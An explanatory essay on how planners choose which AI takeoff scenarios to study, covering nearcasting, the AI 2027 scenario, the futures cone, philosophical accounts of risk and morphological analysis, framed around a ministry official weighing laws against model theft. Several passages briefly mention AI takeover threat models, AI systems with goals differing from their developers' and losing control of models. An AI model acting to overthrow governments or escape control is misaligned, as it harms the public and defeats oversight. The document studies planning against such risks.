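# How to select scenarios when planning for an AI takeoff

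## What scenario selection is and the terms it uses

Scenario selection is the step in planning at which an analyst decides which possible futures to study. It matters most when there are more possible futures than anyone has time to work through, and planning for advanced AI is a severe case. For example, an official in a technology ministry might have to advise by June 2027 on whether the law should force AI companies to guard their most capable models against theft, with time to work out only four scenarios properly. She could start from a grid offered by Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group. It combines three answers to how soon human-level AI arrives (in about five years, in about twenty, or business as usual) with three answers to how hard such AI is to make safe. The grid has nine scenarios, even though it leaves out how many companies are in the lead and what rival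 governments do. Before adding either factor, she already has to drop five of the nine, and she won't have tested her advice against those five when she gives it.

### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the definition. Karnofsky wanted a term for AI's effects that left open how closely the systems resemble human minds. He also gave a more detailed test, which an AI system can meet in any of several ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that transforms society. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, for roughly what human workers cost. Or it could itself be the technology that transforms society, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous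 weapons might be. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, is mostly a narrower idea. A system that was excellent at designing experiments and poor at everything else might be transformative without being general, so a planner who looked only for AGI would miss it.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes this from timelines, which concern how long it will be before advanced AI exists. Planners describe a takeoff first by its speed, which ranges from months or years for a slow takeoff to perhaps days or hours for a fast one. They also describe its continuity, which is roughly how well someone could have predicted it by extrapolating the earlier trend. Rapid progress can follow a smooth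 curve and slow progress can come in jumps, although people often use "fast" and "discontinuous" as if they meant the same thing. A third feature is the number of leading actors, which CeSIA calls polarity. One developer (a company, government or consortium that builds frontier AI) may pull far ahead, or several may advance side by side. CeSIA also considers how similar the AI systems are to one another, since a flaw in a shared design would appear in all of them at once.

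Speed, continuity and the number of leaders are parameters, meaning features of the world whose values differ between scenarios. Their values are related. A fast takeoff, for example, probably makes a single leader more likely, because rivals have less time to catch up. A planner also has to judge parameters together, as Convergence Analysis shows with its own grid. Most people would prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but if safety turns out to be easy, the earlier date could be better.

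A scenario is a described course of events, or a combination of parameter values, that someone studies without claiming it will happen. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found that they share most of their vocabulary, so the frequent complaint from writers on the subject that nobody agrees what the word means looks overdone. Scenarios do differ in purpose. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study that used scenario writing to explore the effects of generative AI on news, separates predictive scenarios (what will happen) from explorative ones (what can happen) and normative ones (how to reach a chosen target). The official needs explorative scenarios. A predictive scenario is close to a forecast, which is a claim about how likely an event is or when it will occur.

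### Why planners use scenarios where forecasts are weak

Planners need more than one scenario because forecasters cannot say with confidence when transformative AI will arrive or how fast it will improve afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. In November 2026, Patel (2026) brought together two researchers with very different forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at above 50% and expected superintelligence in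 2027. Ege Erdil put the chance of such an explosion at about 20% and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked the similar-sounding question of when every occupation could be automated, they answered 2098, 56 years later. Better definitions would not remove the whole spread, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

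The arrival of transformative AI is hard to forecast because good forecasters begin with a base rate, the frequency of an event in a set of similar past cases, and no such set exists here. Forecasters have also done poorly recently. According to the count in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), most of them underestimated AI progress over the previous eighteen months.

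Scenarios let a planner ask whether a policy would still work if a given future came about. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first settling how likely one is. Similarly, Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the world needs a workable plan whichever of them is right. A 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years is more than enough reason to plan for one.

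Planners still have to judge probability later. Convergence Analysis, which argues for scenario planning, concedes that few strategies will work in every scenario, so a planner whose preferred strategy works in only some of them has to judge whether those are likelier than the rest. By then, the scenarios have given her a better idea of which forecasts she needs. An older worry is that scenarios can drift away from reality and mislead the people who rely on them. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008) repeats the standard reply that the fault then lies with the particular scenario rather than the method, and that even an unrealistic scenario can help a discussion by showing why it is unrealistic. That seems a fair defence of the method, but it also means that the value of the exercise depends almost entirely on which scenarios the planner picks.

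### Three selection rules

A selection rule is the test a future must pass before anyone spends time on it. Neither futures studies nor AI governance has a standard list of these rules, and analysts use different names for much the same rule. For convenience, the rules can be grouped by whether they test for closeness to the present, logical possibility or foreseeability, though some projects mix all three.

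An analyst who wants near-actual futures keeps scenarios that differ little from the present world or from its current course. She leaves today's companies, governments and training methods in place and changes only what the question requires. The clearest example is nearcasting, the practice of answering strategic questions as if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. Its appeal is that she knows this world in detail, but the worry is that transformative AI would, by definition, change the world she is holding fixed.

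Logical possibility is a far looser test. A future passes if its description contains no contradiction, whether or not anyone can say how it would come about. The closest method in practice is morphological analysis, in which analysts list all combinations of parameter values and strike out those they judge inconsistent. This avoids excluding a future just because nobody can imagine what would cause it, but it can leave a large number of futures to consider. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield in which five variables produced 486 combinations, too many for the two researchers to work through one by one.

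A future is foreseeable if a competent analyst can now describe a mechanism, supported by evidence, that would produce it. It may look nothing like 2026, provided the analyst can explain the steps that lead there. Few people use the word "foreseeable" this way. "Plausible" is more common, often with further conditions, as when Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. People can dispute how much evidence is enough and who counts as competent.

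The official can see the difference by trying three candidate scenarios. In the standstill, a company completes a transformative AI in 2032, and the leading companies, the gaps between them and the laws that apply to them are the same as in 2026. In the runaway, a company's AI systems take over its research, each generation arrives sooner than the last, and within a year or so the company has an AI that no rival or government can match. In the hidden inventor, an unknown programmer finds a training method that runs on a home computer and overnight builds an AI better than all the others.

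If she wants near-actual futures, she selects only the standstill, although a careful nearcaster would probably set it at an earlier date. If logical possibility is enough, she has to select all three. If she wants foreseeable futures, she selects the runaway and rejects the hidden inventor because it has no known mechanism. She also rejects the standstill unless someone can explain how the industry stood still for six years.

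The evidence for the runaway is real but incomplete. On 5 November 2026, the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check how strong the feedback is. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, finds the case strong enough to give a one-in-three chance of an AI able to overthrow the government within a year if there is no slowdown.

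Her advice depends on which rule she uses. In the standstill, a company whose model is stolen loses some of its lead, and moderate security might be enough. In the runaway, theft could be disastrous. Christiano worries that China could steal the system in the middle of the explosion, after which the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. That is a reason to put strict security in place early. In the hidden inventor, a law that binds the big companies achieves nothing.

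### Possible, plausible and probable futures

Futures studies, the field that examines alternative futures and how people think about them, has sorted its material in a similar way for decades. Norman Henchey distinguished possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures in 1978. Charles Taylor drew a "cone of plausibility" for the US Army War College in 1990, and Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold used a cone to portray Henchey's classes in 1994. The point of the cone is the present moment, and it widens as it runs forward in time. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, tells this history and gives the fullest version of the classes:

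- Projected: the single future that continues present dynamics, business as usual.
- Probable: futures that people think likely, usually on the strength of current trends.
- Plausible: futures that could happen given how people now understand the world to work.
- Possible: futures that might happen, but only with knowledge that nobody yet has. Voros's example is warp drive.
- Preposterous: futures that people dismiss as ridiculous or impossible.

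Each class sits inside the next. Potential futures that nobody has imagined lie beyond them all. Preferable futures can fall anywhere inside the cone, because people can prefer almost anything.

Voros's classes match the three selection rules only loosely. Foreseeable futures are close to his plausible ones, but with a stricter requirement for evidence. Logically possible futures extend well beyond his possible ones and include much of his preposterous class, since a future can be ridiculous without being contradictory. Near-actual futures resemble his projected future, but Voros allows the projected future to be the most probable one, whereas a future very close to the present can still be unlikely, as the standstill is.

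Voros insists that the classes are subjective judgements made at a particular moment. The Apollo 11 moon landing passed through most of them, from preposterous to projected, before it became history. A planner who sorts AI futures in 2026 should expect some to change class before she has to decide. John Verdon, a reader of Voros's article, objected that the cone leads people to imagine change as running in straight lines, when it can also be exponential or come as a sudden transition, as when water turns to ice. The cone is therefore seriously limited as a picture of takeoff, where the speed and continuity of change are in dispute.

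The cone names degrees of possibility but does not explain what makes a future possible. *Scenarios and counterfactuals as modal narratives* (Booth, Rowlinson and colleagues, 2009) addresses that question. It groups scenarios with historians' counterfactuals, which are stories about what might have happened had some event gone otherwise. It calls both "modal narratives", a term that several of the same researchers introduced in *Project hindsight* (Clark, Booth and colleagues, 2007) for narratives that explore necessity, possibility and contingency. Booth and colleagues complain that writers on scenarios have mostly avoided discussing their assumptions about these concepts and about causation. The comparison is useful because historians face a similar problem when they look back. A historian who asks what would have followed if a battle had gone the other way must decide how much else to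 change along with it, and whether that outcome was ever possible. Unlike the planner, the historian can consult archives on the second question.

### Naming the decision first

The futures that matter to a planner depend on what she has to decide, so she can't identify them with a selection rule alone. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is unusually open about its criteria in *The future of AI*, which presents five scenarios chosen to be diverse, thought-provoking and plausible. Those criteria make sense for getting many policymakers to test many policies, but the official couldn't use them to check whether the five scenarios cover her question about theft. Once she has written the question down, she can treat two futures as one if the same law would be best in both, and use the freed slot for a future in which a different law would be better.

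She also has to say whose decision it is. Convergence Analysis observes that one actor may be able to change a parameter that is fixed for another. A small company has to take as given whether security standards exist, but the ministry decides this, so it belongs among her options rather than her scenarios. Sarma and colleagues add that two people can accept the same forecast and still choose differently, because a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. They also suggest that decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given action would change that chance.

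If two futures don't diverge until 2035, the official has no reason to choose differently for them in June 2027, unless what she does then will be hard to undo. The date of her decision also determines how much she can still learn. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide in advance which signs would make them reassess, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. If a sign like that could plausibly appear before June, and she would be able to see it, she can leave one of her four scenario slots open. If it would appear later, or only inside a company that doesn't share its data, she has to choose all four scenarios based on what she knows now.

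## Choosing futures that stay close to the present

A future can be close to the present because it resembles today's world or because today's trends seem to be heading there. An analyst who wants near-actual futures has to decide which kind of closeness she means, because the two soon lead to different scenarios. The standstill on the official's list resembles 2026 almost exactly but is very unlikely. A world in which AI systems do most AI research by 2030 would look strange to anyone living now, but it may well be where the trends lead.

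### Nearcasting: a world like today's

Karnofsky proposed nearcasting in 2022 because many actions that would help under one theory of how AI develops would do harm under another. Slowing down, for example, looks wise if the main danger is an AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended, but reckless if the main danger is a less careful rival. To choose between such actions, a planner needs to know how serious each danger is, which is hard to judge for a technology that may be decades away. Nearcasting avoids this problem by assuming that the technology arrives in a world much like today's. Karnofsky took the idea from the Now-Cast on the American news site FiveThirtyEight, which estimated who would win an election held today, an easier task than predicting the result on election day.

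The nearcast follows an imaginary AI company called Magma, a name Karnofsky borrowed from Ajeya Cotra's analysis of AI takeover. Magma's leaders have good reason to think that within about a year they could build an AI able to automate scientific and technological research. They would train it much as companies trained models in 2022, by giving it a wide variety of tasks and having people approve or disapprove of the results. Researchers still know little about what goes on inside such a model. AI has many new commercial uses, but it has not fully automated research, pushed economic growth above 30% a year (roughly ten times the world's rate in 2022), or given anyone a decisive advantage over everyone else.

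Magma can also hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a competitor releasing a similar, less safe one in the meantime. This could be because Magma is well ahead in money and talent, or because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is. The official would have to be careful with this assumption. A stolen model would shorten the delay, so a law against theft changes how much time Magma has, which the nearcast holds fixed.

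Karnofsky hoped for three benefits and called all of them speculative. First, a nearcast gives planners a starting point. Once they know what they would do in a world like today's, they can ask which expected changes would alter the answer. Second, it points them towards futures that are both easy to picture and dangerous. If transformative AI comes soon, the world will have changed little by then and people will have little time to react, so thinking done in advance is worth more. Third, planners can repeat the exercise every few years and see how their conclusions change. A nearcaster who starts in December 2026 has to include AI systems that already speed up their own developer's research, as METR reported of Anthropic, though a nearcaster in 2022 could leave them out. Karnofsky thought the field had hardly any other feedback loops, though he didn't consider this a good one.

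Karnofsky's main reservation was that people may reason poorly about hypothetical futures. Most of the best human knowledge rests on observation and experiment, which a nearcast lacks, so he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards. He still thought it worth doing, partly because he found the evidence against futurists weaker than commonly believed, and partly because earlier futurists rarely attached probabilities to their predictions. Planners have to judge which features of a scenario are too specific to rely on. For example, they can reasonably predict that the world will warm over the coming decades, but not whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now. Karnofsky trusted predictions of what technology will make possible at a given price more than predictions of which products people will use. By that standard, the assumption that Magma can build the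 AI is safer than the assumption that it has time to wait, which depends on how its rivals behave.

### How the assumptions fix the speed of takeoff

Two of the nearcast's assumptions together imply a fast takeoff. If transformative AI is about a year away and the world has barely changed, nearly all the change has to come afterwards, and quickly. This fixes the takeoff speed, which a planner would normally want to leave open. Karnofsky acknowledged this and named it as a key way in which reality would probably differ from the nearcast. He expected the transition to go much faster than most people imagine, but not quite that fast.

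Suppose that takeoff is slow, with AI taking over a larger share of work every year for ten years. One year before the end, the economy and probably politics have already been through nine years of upheaval. That world doesn't resemble today's, so an analyst who only studies scenarios that resemble the present will exclude it, however likely a slow takeoff is. If all her scenarios then involve a fast takeoff, their agreement comes from her selection rule and isn't evidence that takeoff will be fast.

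Karnofsky accepted this because a fast takeoff depends on a small number of momentous decisions, such as whether to deploy one very powerful system, and people can think those through. In a slower takeoff, a company might decide twenty times a year whether to release a system slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than what is already out. He proposed working out the fast case first and then generalising to the slower one, but the conclusions may not carry over well. A ministry can insist on a thorough security review before one momentous release, but twenty reviews a year need a permanent staff, and by the twentieth the companies will have learned how to pass them. The official should probably make one of her four scenarios a slower takeoff.

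### AI 2027: a path that follows the trends

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, kept close to the present in the other sense. They published the scenario in April 2025 as their best guess about the coming years, and they were aiming at predictive accuracy. (Kokotajlo's team has since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe as a proposal and not a prediction.)

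*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, with no particular ending in mind. The team began with the months up to mid-2025, then repeatedly worked out what would probably follow until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They extrapolated trends such as the growth in training computation. GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3, and the scenario's Agent-1 takes 200 times as much as GPT-4. They also used their experience at OpenAI, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how an AI race might go. The leading company, OpenBrain, is fictional, and its competitors are 3 to 9 months behind. The first draft led to a race, and the team later added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises but has the leaders slow down.

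Each period in the AI 2027 scenario differs only modestly from the one before, but the differences add up. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, describes most of the economy being automated by about 2029 and people starting to colonise space soon afterwards. An analyst who selected only futures that resemble 2025 would have excluded that ending.

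The team's confidence also falls as the story goes on. Their tabletop exercises start in April 2027, when an American company has built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen it. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, this is the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The team thought that governments were unlikely to intervene heavily before then, and that no AI company's security would soon be good enough to keep China out. After that the games diverge. Most end in superintelligence, but in some the governments barely react, in others somebody invades Taiwan, and a few lead to a third world war. The point of divergence may be the most useful result for a planner, since one storyline might be enough up to that point but she needs several after it.

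The year in the title of AI 2027 was the team's most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates, by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were later. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because shifting the whole story would have taken a lot of work without changing its lessons much. Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning faster than about four in five of the futures they expected.

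The most likely year can come well before the median because an event can be delayed by decades but can't happen in the past. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and there is a 75% chance that the event comes after 2027. An official who mistook 2027 for the forecaster's median would plan for a date two years too early. But 2027 would be a sensible year to pick if she wanted a hard test for her law.

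### Why the likeliest path can still be unlikely

Adding detail lowers the odds further. Suppose a scenario has twenty steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all twenty happen is 0.9^20, or about 12%. It would be about 36% if each step had a 95% chance, and about 1% if each had an 80% chance.

A scenario can be the most likely single path even though reality will probably depart from it. Suppose a scenario has twenty steps, each with one alternative that has a 10% chance, and a departure at one step doesn't change the odds at later steps. The scenario then has a probability of about 12%, nine times that of a path that departs from it only at one particular step (about 1.4%). But there are twenty such paths, with a combined probability of 27%, and the futures with exactly two departures have another 29%. A planner should therefore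 expect reality to depart from the scenario a couple of times, and should check whether her policy would still work if it did.

The official may not need the whole path to come true. If her case for strict security rests on only three of the twenty steps, and those three don't depend on the others, the chance that all three happen is 73%.

Critics can also misuse this arithmetic by multiplying probabilities that don't take the earlier steps into account. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI automates coding by a certain date and a 50% chance that AI research speeds up sharply, then multiplies the two to get 25%. If a speed-up is 90% likely once AI has automated coding, the chance of both is 45%.

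Kokotajlo and colleagues knew they were describing one future among many. They argue that a concrete path lets people see later who was right, and forces those who disagree to say where, so the argument can be about a particular step. To encourage such challenges, the AI Futures Project pays $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Writing a scenario can also change the writer's mind. A forecaster who signs as romeo (2025) spent three Sundays on *A 2032 Takeoff Story* and by the end no longer fully endorsed some of its details, because writing them down had prompted a closer look. This is one person's experience, but it seems plausible.

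Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, did not happen as written, but it was still useful. It placed sweeping controls on AI chip exports in mid-2024, and they came in late 2022. It also included a rise in AI propaganda that, Astral Codex Ten concedes, had not appeared by the spring of 2025. An official who had read the scenario in 2021 and prepared for export controls would have been ahead of most of her colleagues. That is a good reason to write detailed paths, though it doesn't make any one of them more likely.

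### Closeness and probability

Some philosophers think the closeness of a future matters in its own right, not only as a rough guide to how likely that future is. Pritchard, in *Risk* (2015), holds that an event can be risky because it could easily happen, even when it is very improbable. He ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been, by how much the actual world would have to change to reach them. On his account, the risk of an event depends on the nearest world in which it happens, and the risk is higher the nearer that world is.

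Pritchard's main example is a pair of bombs, each with a one in 14 million chance of going off. One explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the national lottery. The other explodes if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence in Polish during her next speech. Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is clearly riskier, because only a few balls have to fall differently for it to explode. The same idea explains why engineers want backups. If a nuclear power station has a single safety system, one failure is enough for a disaster, however rare such failures are. A second system puts the disaster further away, because both systems would have to fail.

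In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) described the two bombs to 105 people. Participants tended to prefer facing the horse-and-football bomb, but most judged the two risks equal, and only about one in three thought the lottery bomb riskier. Some may not have believed the stated odds. Starting from a bookmaker's odds of 5,000 to 1 for a similar football result, Ebert and colleagues estimated the real chance of all three events needed to set off the horse-and-football bomb at about one in 125 billion.

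Their more serious objection is that nobody could use Pritchard's account to make a decision. Someone about to drill into a wall in a 1970s house in Western Australia wants to know the risk that it contains asbestos. No world is closer to the actual world than itself, so if the wall does contain asbestos, the risk is at its maximum. She can't call the risk low without taking a view on whether the wall contains asbestos. Pritchard has replied that she can still make a reasonable estimate from limited information. Smith, in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023), answers that a low risk on Pritchard's account implies that there is no asbestos, so she can't reasonably judge the risk to be low until she can reasonably judge that the wall is free of it. Grossi, in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, accepts and defends the idea that everything true is at maximum risk, but wants to keep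 the probabilistic notion of risk as well. A planner needs the probabilistic notion because, if a runaway takeoff is going to happen in 2029, its risk on Pritchard's account is already at the maximum, and she has no way of knowing that.

Ebert and colleagues also change the lottery so that the six numbers lie between 1 and 99. The odds fall to about one in a billion, but only a few balls still have to fall differently, so Pritchard's account implies that the risk stays the same, which seems wrong. They suggest that people have two legitimate notions of risk, one based on probability and the other on normalcy, where an event is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. The standstill is remote by the second measure, even though it closely resembles 2026.

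*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* raises another objection, which is that if distance from the actual world determines risk, radical change is low-risk by definition. Hardly anyone who worries about AI would accept that an existential catastrophe is a low risk because the world afterwards would look so different. A planner who reasoned like this would sometimes guard against a mild harm before an equally probable and worse one, just because the worse one was further from the actual world. This is a good argument against measuring the distance to the outcome, but it has less force against measuring the distance to the trigger. The lottery bomb, for example, would kill many people, but only a few balls would have to fall differently to set it off.

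Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, combine closeness with the proportion of worlds in which an event happens. They give each possible world a similarity score above 0 and up to 1, with the actual world at 1, and define risk as follows:

risk of an event = total score of the worlds in which it happens ÷ total score of all the worlds

The worked example has five worlds with scores of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. If a runaway takeoff happens in just one of the worlds that score 0.7, its risk is 0.7 ÷ 3, or about 23%. If it happens only in the world that scores 0.1, its risk is about 3%. Counting each world equally would give 20% in either case. If it happens in both of those worlds, its risk is the sum of the two, or about 27%.

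That last property matters for planning because, on Pritchard's account, the risk that at least one of several things happens is no higher than the risk of the closest one. A planner with thirty fairly remote ways to lose control of a model would have no more to worry about than a planner with one. Hirvelä and Paterson avoid this result, and they also avoid treating every true claim as maximally risky. However, choosing the scores is difficult. They obey the ordinary rules of probability, and Hirvelä and Paterson suggest treating the theory as a way to assign starting probabilities, with closer worlds getting higher ones. A planner who took closeness to mean resemblance to 2026 would give the standstill one of the highest starting probabilities. She would need to score worlds by how easily events could lead to them, and there is no agreed way to do that for takeoff.

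### Events that are unlikely but easy to trigger

Assa (2026), in *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, brings closeness into the formal study of risk management, with examples from banking and flood control. Assa distinguishes how probable a claim is from whether an institution is entitled to rely on it. Suppose there are five equally likely situations, and an institution must take three of them seriously, including the actual one. One claim is true in exactly those three. Another is true in the actual situation and the two that the institution can set aside. Both claims have a probability of 60%, but the institution is entitled to rely only on the first, because only the first is true in every situation it must take seriously. Even a claim with a probability of 90% fails this test if it is false in one of those situations.

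Suppose a company tells the official that its security is 90% likely to hold through 2027. If the other 10% is a string of strange coincidences, she might accept that. If it is the chance that one engineer with full access changes his mind, she shouldn't certify the security as sound, even though the probability is the same. Assa calls claims of the second kind likely but fragile, and thinks they need the most attention because the high probability is so reassuring. The twenty-step arithmetic also applies here, since twenty safeguards may each be 90% likely to work and still be unlikely to all work.

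Assa also describes a looser standard, called working commitment, under which an institution acts on a scenario without accepting it as true. For example, a bank regulator can require banks to hold more cash in case of a chain of bank failures, even if none is under way. If the harm would be severe enough, the inability to rule it out may justify precautions. A planner who studies a scenario does much the same thing, and she avoids the asbestos problem because she makes no claim about whether the event will happen.

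Two takeoff events with the same probability may therefore deserve different treatment. Suppose the official sees two ways a frontier model could speed up a rival country's AI research by the end of 2027, and gives each a 1% chance. In one, an employee copies the model and hands it over. In the other, the rival government recruits a complete research team, secretly builds a data centre and works out the training method. The copying takes one decision by one person and might give no warning, but requiring two people to approve any transfer would make it much harder. The secret project takes many steps, and intelligence agencies would have several chances to notice it. If she has room for only one more scenario, she should probably choose the copying, because her law can do more to prevent it.

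Events that are easy to trigger also tend to have many chances to happen. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious incident each time a company gives an AI system new permissions. If the company does this 500 times and each occasion is independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 39%. Dismissing the danger because it is small on a single occasion is a mistake about probability, and asking how easily the event could happen is a good way to catch it.

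When a planner knows how likely a scenario is and how much harm it would do, knowing how close it is to the present adds little. A bomb triggered by a one-in-a-billion lottery draw is safer than one triggered by a one-in-14-million draw, even if the two lotteries are otherwise very similar. Closeness is more useful when she can't estimate the odds but can count the safeguards that would have to fail, which will often be the case with takeoff.

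### How long the world will go on resembling today's

A planner who picks futures for their resemblance to the present needs to estimate how long that resemblance will last. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, addresses this by sketching three paths that differ in which of AI's large effects comes first. On the silent intelligence explosion path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and the world suddenly faces superintelligence. On the turbocharged economy path, AI agents take on larger and larger tasks across many industries, some people grow extremely rich while many others lose their jobs, and the intelligence explosion comes later. On the epistemics-first path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate.

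The silent path, which is essentially Magma's world, is the only one where artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in a world much like today's. In the turbocharged economy, different groups may hold power by the time AGI arrives, and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry. On the epistemics-first path, people who use the right systems will understand their situation far better than anyone can now, and very large agreements may become feasible. Forethought would prepare for the silent path by getting ready to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. For the epistemics-first path, it would lay the groundwork for much more ambitious coordination and give less weight to plans that depend on how people make collective decisions today.

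Karnofsky thought that worlds like Magma's deserved extra attention because people preparing now would have unusual influence there. Forethought grants that few others would be paying attention on the silent path, but it sees opportunities on the other paths too and doubts that today's planners are often well placed to help on the silent one. It also doubts that AI will have little effect on the world until the last moment. Existing systems seem close to being able to cause large changes, technology rarely advances in big jumps, and people can adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough. Forethought suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture. Psychology gives this suspicion some support, since people tend to judge an event more probable when they can imagine it easily, as Ebert and colleagues recount. Karnofsky chose his nearcast partly because it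 was easy to picture. That is a fair reason to start with a scenario, but a nearcaster should not treat it as a reason to expect that future.

Forethought would still have many people work on the near future, for a different reason. Planners can predict AI's early effects better than its later ones, and only people working before the early effects arrive can shape them. They may also be able to change the order in which effects arrive, for example by investing early in tools that help people coordinate. If the official's ministry funds research of that kind, she may have some control over the order of events, so she shouldn't treat it as fixed in every scenario.

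She can also use the question of what comes first to estimate how long her assumptions will hold. She lists the features of today's world that her law depends on and asks which early effect of AI would remove each of them. For example, a rule about vetting employees assumes that people handle the models. It will protect much less once companies let AI agents run their servers, which in a turbocharged economy could happen well before artificial general intelligence. Forethought suggests judging when such a change might happen by looking at what technology it requires, how hard people are already pushing for it, and how fast users would take it up. If she estimates two or three years, a scenario set in today's world is enough for the law's first years. For later years, she needs a scenario in which AI agents already run the servers, or a clause that makes parliament review the law by 2029.

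## Choosing from everything that is logically possible

Hardly any imagined future contradicts itself, so an analyst who rejected only contradictions would reject almost nothing. *60+ Possible Futures*, an online list of ways the story of artificial general intelligence (AGI) might go, includes one in which aliens melt every computer into green goo to stop people from building it. But the list's compiler agreed to add new suggestions only if they seemed at least 0.01% likely. Analysts who start from everything possible nearly always add another test to shorten the list, and that test mostly determines which scenarios they study.

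### Kinds of possibility

A logically possible future is also physically possible if it obeys the laws of nature, which seem to rule out data centres that signal to each other faster than light. It is technically possible by a given date if people could build what it requires by then with the knowledge and resources they would have. *60+ Possible Futures* has separate entries for worlds where AGI is impossible in theory, where it would take too much energy and material, and where people aren't clever enough to work out how to build it. In the last two, AGI is physically possible but not technically possible.

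The scenario of the hidden inventor with a world-beating AI on a home computer is probably physically possible, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than most desktop computers use. Nobody can say whether it is technically possible, because nobody knows what training method he would use.

Planners mostly work with possibility relative to what they know. A future is possible for the official if nothing she knows rules it out. Some futures that pass this test are logically impossible, because planners can only rule out the contradictions that someone has noticed. For example, nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π. For all anyone knows it is a 7, but if it isn't, then it is logically impossible for it to be a 7. Whether any training method can guarantee that an AI keeps its goals may also be a question of mathematics. If so, either the future in which researchers find such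 a method or the future in which none exists is logically impossible, and the official has to plan without knowing which.

Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, uses "possible" to mean consistent with current knowledge, and warns against confusing this with what someone can bring about. The number of sun-like stars in the galaxy may be even, but nobody can make it even. Similarly, a scenario in which the United States and China sign an AI treaty shows at most that a treaty is possible, not that the official's ministry could get one signed.

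A more basic worry is that the less people know, the more futures they have to count as possible. Someone who knew nothing about computers would have to take every story about AI seriously. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, proposes a stricter standard that requires a future to be consistent with at least roughly correct knowledge of how the system basically works. That seems sensible for the climate, where the basic physics is well understood. It is harder to apply to takeoff, because much of the disagreement is about those basics.

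### How morphological analysis works

Morphological analysis starts from every combination of parameter values. The analyst then compares the values two at a time, removes any combination that contains an inconsistent pair, and groups what remains into a few scenarios.

Suppose the official uses three parameters with two values each: whether the leading developers are level or one is ahead, whether the gap between first and second is under or over a year, and whether the leader's security is weak or strong. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Level developers can't be more than a year apart, so she removes the two combinations that have level developers and a gap of over a year, leaving six.

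Comparing pairs of values instead of whole combinations saves a lot of work as the grid grows. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) gives the example of four parameters with four values each, which produce 256 combinations but only 96 pairs. Pairs can miss contradictions that only arise among three values, so a careful analyst also checks some triplets.

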